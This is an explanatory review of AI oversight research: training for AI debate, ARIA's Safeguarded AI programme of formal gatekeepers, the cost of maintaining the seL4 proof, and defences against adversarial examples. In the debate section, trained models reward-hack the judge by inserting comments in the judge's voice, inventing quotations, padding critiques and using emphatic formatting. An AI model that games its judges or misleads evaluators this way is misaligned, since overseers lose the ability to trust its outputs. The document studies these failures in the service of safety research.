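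In the baseline, Alice learned crude hacks, inserting comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who is absent from this setup. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, Alice's skill at persuading the judge carried over to unseen problems better than her mathematical skill did. They suspect that the judge has much the same weaknesses on every question.

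This study could test the 2018 theory's prediction that extra turns should help a limited judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were least reliable with no critic, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to the critique. The weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy with that third turn as the normal judge did with two. The normal judge gained nothing from a third turn. These results fit the theory, but the debates were poor. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice answered in capital letters.

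Instructions made little difference by the end of training. In some runs, Alice was told to give wrong answers, and training restored her to about the same peak accuracy as before. In others, Bob was told to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, just like a Bob told to attack. Kenton and colleagues call the prompt for wrong answers a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during its own training might not stop so easily.

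### What the team had to adjust

Debate failed in the early runs. Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. The team then told Bob to stay within a word limit and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words behaved similarly and reached similar peaks. At 150 words, though, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to fool the judge by default, unless the rules restrain them.

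They also cut the learning rate fourfold, because training two opposed players at the normal rate was unstable.

Irving and colleagues already limited the length of debaters' statements in 2018, but for a different reason than DeepMind. In their theorem, short statements keep the whole debate small enough for a judge with limited computing power to read. That judge never makes a mistake, so a long critique cannot win by being long. DeepMind's limit corrects for a judge who can be swayed by length. Someone who examined the theorem's assumptions before training would have known to ask how the judge errs, but the answer came from experiments, which had shown as early as 2023 that AI judges tend to prefer longer text. The proofs also don't provide a specific limit, such as 150 words.

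Theorems about perfect play describe the end of training but leave out how the players get there, so they do not address the learning rate. Lechner and colleagues want research on supervising stronger AI systems to centre on learning, but their own results would not determine a learning rate either.

The lower learning rate also makes the main result harder to interpret. The debate arm learned at a quarter of the baseline's normal rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, whereas all of the baseline's training did. Some of the delay in reward hacking could come from slower learning, and a baseline at the reduced rate would show how much. This concern applies less to the advantage of three turns over two, because both of those arms have two players.

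Several other adjustments failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions made hacking faster. When Alice wrote her solution as short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Doubly-efficient debate also relies on breaking an argument into small steps, but in this experiment no opponent pointed the judge to a bad step. Preliminary runs did no better than the baseline when the debaters could draw or when Bob was a separate model that did not learn. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

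### Other teams, other results

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on contest mathematics using Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. They attribute this to an easier set of problems, most of which the model could already solve, and to a tight limit on its private reasoning, which Wells and colleagues imposed to make the problems harder. The two results may be more alike than they seem, because DeepMind's own critic also fooled the judge until the team limited the length of its responses.

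*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, questions whether the critic needs to learn. They imitated training without changing any weights. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker judge scored every debate. Choosing the best-scoring of *n* random solutions puts pressure on Alice much as training does, and a larger *n* adds more. They could put pressure on Bob separately in the same way. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions.

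When Gould and colleagues put pressure on Alice alone, the judge accepted more of her programs while fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting Alice reply helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. A critic under pressure to win did not measurably raise accuracy over an ordinary critic that had only a prompt, which fits poorly with DeepMind's finding that a critic that doesn't learn is no help. Gould and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. Their method applies much less pressure than real training does, and a stronger critic may matter only once Alice has learned to beat an ordinary one.

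One of their examples shows how a judge can be right for a bad reason. A program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. After a weak critique, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique lowered this to zero with a counterexample in which a walker starts midway between two points and must visit both. The critic was right that the formula's answer of 6 steps is wrong, but it gave the true average as 4. The average is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first point and four more on average to cross to the other.

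Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in May 2026, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, again without training. In their version of debate, the critic may agree with the proposed answer. They compared debate with consultancy and scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate, in points |
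|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges did much less of their own checking after a critique. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards a mistake. Replies after the opening critique added nothing. The results depended heavily on the prompt's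 wording, and a simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In May, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that the judge's own ability did not predict where debate would help. But by June, their paper *When does debate help a weak judge?* had added mathematics problems and described the condition for debate to help as a threshold of judge ability. The experiments used so few pairs of models that either account could be wrong.

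All of these teams used short debates that resemble the 2018 game rather than the later protocols that repair its proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested one of those later protocols by building the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

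### Human judges and AI judges

The 2018 debate proposal used a human judge, while most of the 2026 experiments use a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

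Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), which fits a group of 92 judges with 38 right before and 53 after. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When small groups judged the same debate and voted, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

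The AI judges did not improve comparably in most settings. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

The contrast is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The commercial models started at 85% accuracy or more, which left them little room to improve, and even after a harmful debate Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold beliefs about the topic, half of them false, the models started near 50%, much as the people had. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained ten points and GPT-4o seven, both significant gains, while the other three commercial models changed little. Debate therefore corrects some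 AI judges, but nobody can yet predict which ones. The experiments also provide little evidence about judges facing questions too hard for them, since the models seem to have known most of the answers already.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Some debates contained arguments designed to exploit known biases. These arguments moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. (The study kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average debater would probably have less effect.) The debaters in this study and in Carro and colleagues' had not been trained against their judges. DeepMind's Bob learned to exploit the judge only through training, and a model trained against human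 raters might well find such arguments by itself. The gains that Carro and colleagues measured are therefore those available without such training.

### How far debate has transferred, and what deserves the credit

The debate game has carried over from image classifiers in 2018 to large language models in 2026. The evidence on trained language models comes from only a few cases: Arnesen, Rein and Michael's debaters, the Qwen3 model and a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. Each team also changed the tasks, prompts and order of turns, so the model is only one possible reason for any difference in results. No team has directly tested transfer by taking a complete set-up that worked on one generation of models and running it unchanged on the next.

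The comparison by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to testing whether debate works better with more capable models, because it kept the same protocol across five pairs. The three pairs that benefited were the most capable, which is encouraging for a method meant for stronger models. GPT-4's failure as a debater in 2023 fits this pattern, although the tasks were different. However, a stronger debater helps only if the judge keeps up, and the judge's quality matters even without debate. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that better judges were fooled less deeply in small models with no critic.

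DeepMind took its debate game from theory, which also correctly suggested that more turns would help a weaker judge. But the theory didn't guarantee that the game would work in DeepMind's study, because the judge there rules on Alice's whole final answer, while the judge in the proofs rules on one small question. If Bob exposes a bad step, DeepMind's judge must still work out whether the answer happens to be right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the advantage that theory promises. The word limit and learning rate came from experiment. Neither the game nor these adjustments worked alone, so the credit can't be divided between theory and experiment.

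Of the other successes, that of Elasky and colleagues relied most on measurement. Their condition that the critic must know better than the judge resembles the theorists' assumption that debaters have an advantage, but they found it by comparing models. About half of their gain with the larger Qwen pair depended on the prompt. Carro and colleagues had no training to tune, so their result for human judges comes closest to a direct test of the 2018 idea, though their debates had only three turns and no recursion.

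The adjusted parts, such as the 150-word limit, seem likely to age first. That limit is enough to point out one wrong step in a contest problem, but Kenton and colleagues already find that it stops Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. A flaw in a large software project may need several pages to explain. Raising the limit to allow this would also let Bob return to the long critiques that originally beat the judge.

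## Proofs about software and control systems: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Debate's theorems describe a game, so a developer still has to train a model and hope that it learns to play honestly. Formal verification avoids that step. Engineers state mathematically what a system must never do, then prove that the system, or each of its actions, complies. They have applied the method to operating systems since the 1970s, and more recently to aircraft and car controllers. Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has paid for a programme called Safeguarded AI that tries to extend the method to advanced AI. Within about two years ARIA had dropped much of its original plan, though the mathematics had changed little.

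### What a guarantee contains

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of such a guarantee. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

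Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. Engineers don't need to trust the person or AI system that found the proof, because the checker will reject a bad one.

For example, an AI system might decide each minute how much to charge a battery that supports a local power grid (the numbers here are made up). In the world model, the new charge equals the old charge, plus whatever the AI system adds, plus or minus up to 2 points because demand is unpredictable. The specification requires the charge to stay between 10% and 90%. Engineers also supply a crude backup controller that moves the charge up to 5 points towards 50% each minute. This controller always meets the specification, since even if the charge starts at 90%, it will be at most 87% a minute later.

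A gatekeeper is a program that sits between the AI system and the battery. Suppose the charge is 80% and the AI system tries to add 9 points. Under the model, the charge could end up anywhere from 87% to 91%, so the gatekeeper blocks the action and the backup controller takes over for that minute. If the AI system tries to add 5 points, the charge will end up between 83% and 87%, so the gatekeeper allows it. The battery starts within its limits and every step keeps it there, so by induction it never leaves them.

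*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a similar arrangement for real systems. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup controller could very likely return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this in time, the backup takes over. The alternative is to prove once, before deployment, that a trained network meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

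Both options require more assurance than testing can provide. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges, saying that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that deeper theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison overstates theory's role a little, since engineers presumably learned from the collapses too. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a developer can work out how much of the system's possible behaviour the tests have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

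### Where such a guarantee can fail

The battery proof doesn't depend on how the AI system works, so it would hold for a transformer, a new kind of network or even a person guessing. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that the AI system can remain uninterpretable. The proofs about debate don't depend on architecture either. A gatekeeper that checks each action will transfer to any new architecture, but its world model or specification may be wrong.

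If a heatwave moves the battery's charge by 12 points in one minute, the charge can go outside its limits even though the theorem is still true. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough, especially where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies.

One is to include the doubt in the calculation. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

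(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this gives about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000, so the same world model supports a weaker guarantee as AI systems take on longer tasks. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a set of things people might do and that the verifier check all of them. This keeps the model readable, but if the set includes almost anything people could do, the gatekeeper may have to refuse almost everything.

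They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world in which such plans work must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a hostile plan needs only one route to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover every route using a model that people can audit. Their better reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

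Writing the specification is also difficult. One example in Dalrymple's thesis requires the AI system to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. The formula takes three lines, but somebody has to define "harmed". Engineers can use a measurable stand-in, but one that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, as happens with reward hacking in training.

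This is easier for narrow systems. We can state that a car must not hit anything, and prove things about the car as a whole, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues also list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a tool that translates C programs into Rust and provably preserves the code's behaviour.

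Honesty is hard to guarantee this way. Proving that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for black-box models. Any such method would depend on how the network stores what it knows, so the guarantee would be tied to the architecture and could age as quickly as the method. Gatekeepers are better suited to systems that act on something measurable, and debate is better suited to questions that need human judgement.

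### Proofs about the network itself

A verifier has to analyse a trained network's internal calculations to prove before deployment that the network is safe. Many networks contain units that either pass a number on unchanged or output zero. A network with 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, about a quadrillion, and may behave differently in each. Verification tools instead calculate limits on the network's output that cover many combinations at once, but these limits tend to become too loose to be useful as the network grows. The best-known results of this kind are certificates that small changes to an image cannot change the label a classifier gives it.

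In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, Ammann grants that it may not be feasible to find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She prefers certificates, compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every possible step lowers the number, the system must settle at the bottom. Writing such a function by hand is infeasible for a complex system, but developers can train a second network to propose one, and checking a proposal takes much less computation than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest instead replacing the neural network with ordinary code that an AI system writes and proves correct.

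These methods are designed for controllers with a clear task, whereas language models are far larger and have no comparable specification. AI safety researchers wrote in the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a joint statement of research priorities, that strong assurance of frontier systems (the most capable models) is not yet possible. Unlike a gatekeeper, direct verification also depends on the model's architecture. Retraining changes the weights, so someone has to check the certificate again.

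### What it costs to keep a proof

Proofs about ordinary software have a longer track record. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. Between April 2005 and July 2009, a team in Australia designed seL4 and proved that its C code does exactly what its specification describes, which also implies that the kernel never crashes.

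*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and its proof took 20.5. About 9 of those 20.5 went into reusable general tools, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C. It does not cover the assembly code or the 1,200 lines of C that start the machine.

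Student projects and early work on another processor uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification then found 144 more that testing had missed. Many were typing mistakes or missing checks.

Any change to the kernel can break the proof, and Klein and colleagues found that the effort needed to repair it depends more on what the change affects than on its size.

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
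|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| A call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of single-use permission, under 5% of the code | Not stated | About 1 person-year |

The last of these took a lot of work because it broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. But the team no longer had to fix ordinary programming errors in verified code.

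Upkeep also restricts development, because the maintainers promise to re-verify every change to the main version of seL4. *It's Time* (2016) explains that they are therefore interested only in changes that make the kernel more general. The verified route for sending a message between programs was also slower, taking 227 processor cycles against 188 for the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster one, but the best optimisations depend on the processor generation and each new proof brings a smaller gain. Kernel developers can accept a slower pace of change, but AI developers retrain their models often, so a promise to re-verify every change would be impractical for proofs about a network's weights.

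The team also had to extend the proof to new processors. The original proof was for 32-bit Arm chips. In 2020, Heiser announced a correctness proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, in *RISC-V (RV64) is the third ISA with verified seL4*. The company HENSOLDT Cyber had made the work possible. By August 2021, the RISC-V proofs also covered the compiled program and the kernel's access control, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog, but they were still behind the older Arm proofs.

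In 2021, 12 years after the original proof, seL4 still had no correctness proof for the 64-bit Arm chips used in most phones. In a reply under microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser estimated that finishing it would take "a few person-years" of highly specialised work, which was not fully funded. That is well below the 11 person-years spent on the first seL4-specific proof, but porting a proof to a new chip still takes specialist work and can wait a long time for funding.

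Klein and colleagues explain that security proofs break when the logic is wrong, when the assumptions are unrealistic, or when the proved property doesn't mean what people thought. They consider faulty logic a non-issue in practice for seL4 because the proof assistant Isabelle checks every step. (The first version of the prover-estimator theorem about debate had a logical error.) The assumptions are less secure. The models of the kernel don't represent time, so the theorem that programs cannot read each other's secrets covers very little of what they could learn from how long operations take.

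Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, nonetheless withstood sustained attempts by hired experts to break in during a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The systems they attacked included a manned helicopter. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) describes a kernel that was still gaining users and supporting more processors and features nearly two decades after the work began.

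seL4 took about four years to validate and has kept its value for much longer because people kept paying to maintain the proof. The original theorem covered one version of the code on one type of processor, and without further work it would by now apply only to a kernel that few people run.

### The plan that aged

In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple assigned each of the programme's technical areas an objection to disprove. The first would develop a common mathematical language and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, to show that safety can be specified in the real world. In the second, a machine-learning team would train a certified controller that outperformed its uncertified rivals, to show that certified AI could compete. The third would produce working deployments, perhaps in balancing power grids, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials, to show that people would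 use such systems.

His larger hope was that if researchers agreed that gatekeepers were feasible, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside them. In his simplified game-theoretic model, cooperation depended on how long the work took and how much money it made along the way. He aimed for the work to take less than 15 years and to yield more than 5% of the economic value that unrestricted AI could offer.

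In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think he would probably fund none of the applicants. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and he thought general models would soon acquire most of the abilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA then also cancelled the second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

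Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that £18m intended for machine learning went to tools instead. The whole programme is worth £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build software that attackers cannot break.

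| What the 2024 plan relied on | What had happened by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| A dedicated team must train AI to write world models and proofs | ARIA expects general models to learn this anyway |
| High-risk AI might not become openly available | ARIA calls this hypothesis falsified |
| Countries might agree in time to use gatekeepers | Less likely, according to Ammann |
| A small checker can verify proofs found by an untrusted AI system | Still the basis of the programme |
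| One mathematical language can describe many kinds of system | Still the goal, in nearly the same words |

The three assumptions that failed were forecasts about AI companies and governments. The failure of the second matters most for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems that someone has chosen to put behind it. If anyone can download a dangerous model, the danger remains no matter what careful developers prove about their own systems.

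The mathematical core has changed little. Ammann's version still requires a language that can describe systems with infinitely many states and handle both known probabilities and plain ignorance. It still compares the harm an AI system does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But two years is a short time for mathematics, and the part critics doubt most, an accurate model of a complicated piece of the real world, is now less likely to be tested thoroughly. ARIA is letting the first-phase physical projects finish, but the larger deployments that would have followed won't take place under the original plan. In one first-phase project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

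Cybersecurity places fewer demands on the world model. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control when their equipment communicates over the open internet. ARIA attributes the move to urgency and faster feedback. The shift also brings the programme closer to seL4, where engineers already know how to write specifications, and further from AI systems that deal with people.

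Ammann accepts that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but she is betting that AI agents will change this. So the rapid AI progress that made the machine-learning plan obsolete could make the tools more valuable. ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train their models on the tools, since a proof has to cover every case and is harder to fake than a program that only has to pass some tests.

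As machines write more of the proofs, people have to place more trust in the specifications and assumptions, which AI agents will also help to write. The checker will reject an invalid proof, but it will accept a valid one even if the specification leaves out something important. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions how well alignment methods will keep working through large advances in AI or a change of paradigm, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. People don't need to trust the system a gatekeeper guards, but those who build the gatekeeper will increasingly rely on other AI systems whose good behaviour comes from ordinary alignment training.

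## Defending image classifiers: the defences of 2018 and certified robustness

Research on image classifiers, programs that name what a photograph shows, has tested proved and tuned methods against the same test for years. Debate and formal verification also have long records, but neither includes such a comparison.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker can change a photo of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now calls it a cat. Researchers found this weakness in neural networks more than a decade ago and have not removed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, treat it as a small alignment problem, in which a network and people differ on what counts as a cat. The field suits a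 comparison of methods because researchers use the same few sets of photographs, agree in advance how much an attacker may change, and can test each other's defences. In 2018 one team retested nine defences within months of their acceptance at a conference.

### Nine defences and one retest

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested the defences accepted at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that claimed without proof to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Its attacks stayed within the limit that each defence's inventors had set on changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit was 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

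Seven of the nine relied on an effect that hid their weakness. They had looked strong because the inventors' own tests missed errors that were there all along. Under better tests, six failed completely and one partially. Four of the seven ended with 0% accuracy and two with 5% and 9%, while the partial failure kept 55% on handwritten digits, which are much easier than photographs. (Some inventors had combined their defence with adversarial training, the method described below. These figures are for the new part alone.)

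The models did not change between the acceptance of these papers and the retest. The evidence for the seven defences was a list of attacks that had failed, and it lost its value as soon as someone tried a better attack.

The two defences without a hidden weakness were both forms of adversarial training. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al.) kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 limit, where an undefended network typically keeps none.

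### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a network's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average error small after an attacker has altered every image:

min over θ of the average, over all images x with label y, of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

Here *L* measures the network's error, and δ is the attacker's change to an image, which may move each pixel by at most ε. The inner "max" finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer "min" adjusts the weights to minimise the error that change causes. In practice, training alternates between the two steps.

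If a program could solve the inner problem exactly, a low error on an image would mean that no permitted change could fool the network on it. Madry et al. describe this as a security guarantee against "a well-defined class of adversaries". But nobody can do this for a large network. Instead, a program searches for a damaging change in many small steps and may miss the worst one, so a better search could lower the measured 47%.

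Whether the survival of adversarial training counts in favour of theory depends on how much "theory" has to include. The method has no proof, but its objective states the goal directly, so when somebody finds a stronger attack, developers can put it into the inner step and train again. The failed defences could not be updated in this way, though some of them did come with an explanation. One type processed each image to remove the attacker's changes before classifying it, which sounds reasonable.

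The other surviving defence at ICLR shows that the objective alone settles little. It was closely related to the method of Madry et al., but used a one-step search in its final round of training to save computing. It kept only 15% accuracy, even though the limit was half as large. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount a similar earlier episode in which researchers first used adversarial training against one-step attacks, and attackers then moved on to attacks with several steps.

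Careful testing may also explain some of the success. Athalye and colleagues note that Madry et al. had run all the checks that would have revealed a hidden weakness. Only one idea from the nine papers survived, so nobody can separate the effect of a clear objective from that of careful researchers. The retest also doesn't show how defences with proofs would have done, because Athalye and colleagues left out the two accepted defences that had them.

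### A guarantee from noise

Defences with proofs existed in 2018, but they worked only on small networks or particular designs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave an exact guarantee for randomized smoothing, which others had recently proposed and which works with classifiers of any size.

Take any classifier *f* and an image. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Ask *f* to label every copy, then return the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed version of *f*. Suppose *f* labels at least a share *p*A of the noisy copies "cat" and gives no other label to more than a share *p*B. Then no change to the image of length less than *R* can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

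R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average.

With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the formula gives

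R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker could use up that allowance by changing one pixel by about 163 brightness levels out of 255, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each. The radius grows slowly as the network becomes more certain. Raising *p*A to 0.99 and lowering *p*B to 0.01 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The theorem holds because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap, which limits how differently *f* can label them. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a distance of 0.4. The worst case is the function that labels 90% of the old cloud "cat" but as few copies as possible "cat" in the new cloud. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move. Even for this function, the share of "cat" labels falls only to about 68%, so "cat" still wins the vote. At a distance of 0.64 the share reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends.

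Every other function does at least as well. The argument uses only the labels that *f* gives to noisy images, so it applies equally to a transformer, an older type of network or a design that nobody has invented yet. Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "assumes nothing about f". They also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about *f* than these two shares.

Certification takes a lot of computing time because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and kept the chance of a wrong certificate to 0.1%. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, one certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Sampling also limits the certified radius,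 which would stay just under 4σ even if *f* labelled all 100,000 copies "cat".

Noise also makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled 67% of ordinary ImageNet photos and had a certificate of at least 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 0.5, it correctly labelled 57% and had a certificate of at least 1 for 37%. The theorem holds for every σ, and developers choose the value by experiment.

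The theorem therefore applies unchanged to a new architecture, but useful certificates depend on how well the network classifies noisy images. A network that was not trained on such images mostly mislabels them, and if *p*A falls to a half or less, the procedure gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their networks on noisy images, and each new design needs the same training.

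### Where the two approaches stand in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences with one standard set of attacks and records any stronger attack found later. In April 2026 the leaderboard listed the model of Madry et al. at 44.04% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, three points below the 2018 figure for almost the same limit on perturbation size. The best entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reached 73.71% and still used adversarial training.

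Much of the progress since 2018 came from trial and error with the same training objective. Madry et al.'s network is a WideResNet-34-10, a widely used image classifier design. The best later result with the same design and no extra training images is 58.04%, so better training recipes account for about 14 points. Most of the remainder came from larger networks and more data. The top model trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Researchers were still building on adversarial training in June 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to adversarially trained networks and reports a gain of about 5 points for a small network.

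Many of the leaderboard's other entries did not last. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, all published after the retest, keep less than 2% accuracy. Other scores fell under stronger tests. Stable Neural ODE, a 2021 defence based on Lyapunov stability from control engineering, scored 71.28% on the standard attacks but 64.20% on a stronger test. That is below the 66.56% of the adversarially trained model it seems to have started from, so borrowing a theory from another field did not protect this defence.

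One entry from 2020, which uses a method other than smoothing, has a proof that it will classify at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under any permitted attack. After six years, the best attack has brought its accuracy down to 32.64%, so future attacks can lower it by at most another 0.4 points. The proved figure still holds, but few developers would want the network, because it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about the same as the model of Madry et al. under attack.

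Every defence costs some ordinary accuracy. The best model on RobustBench is right about 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, only a point below the leaderboard's own undefended network. That comparison is flattering, since the best undefended classifiers reach 99.5%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for 186 robust models. Compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar design, they lost on average 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. (Bunzel had to use an approximate match for about half of the models, though for none of those on ImageNet.)

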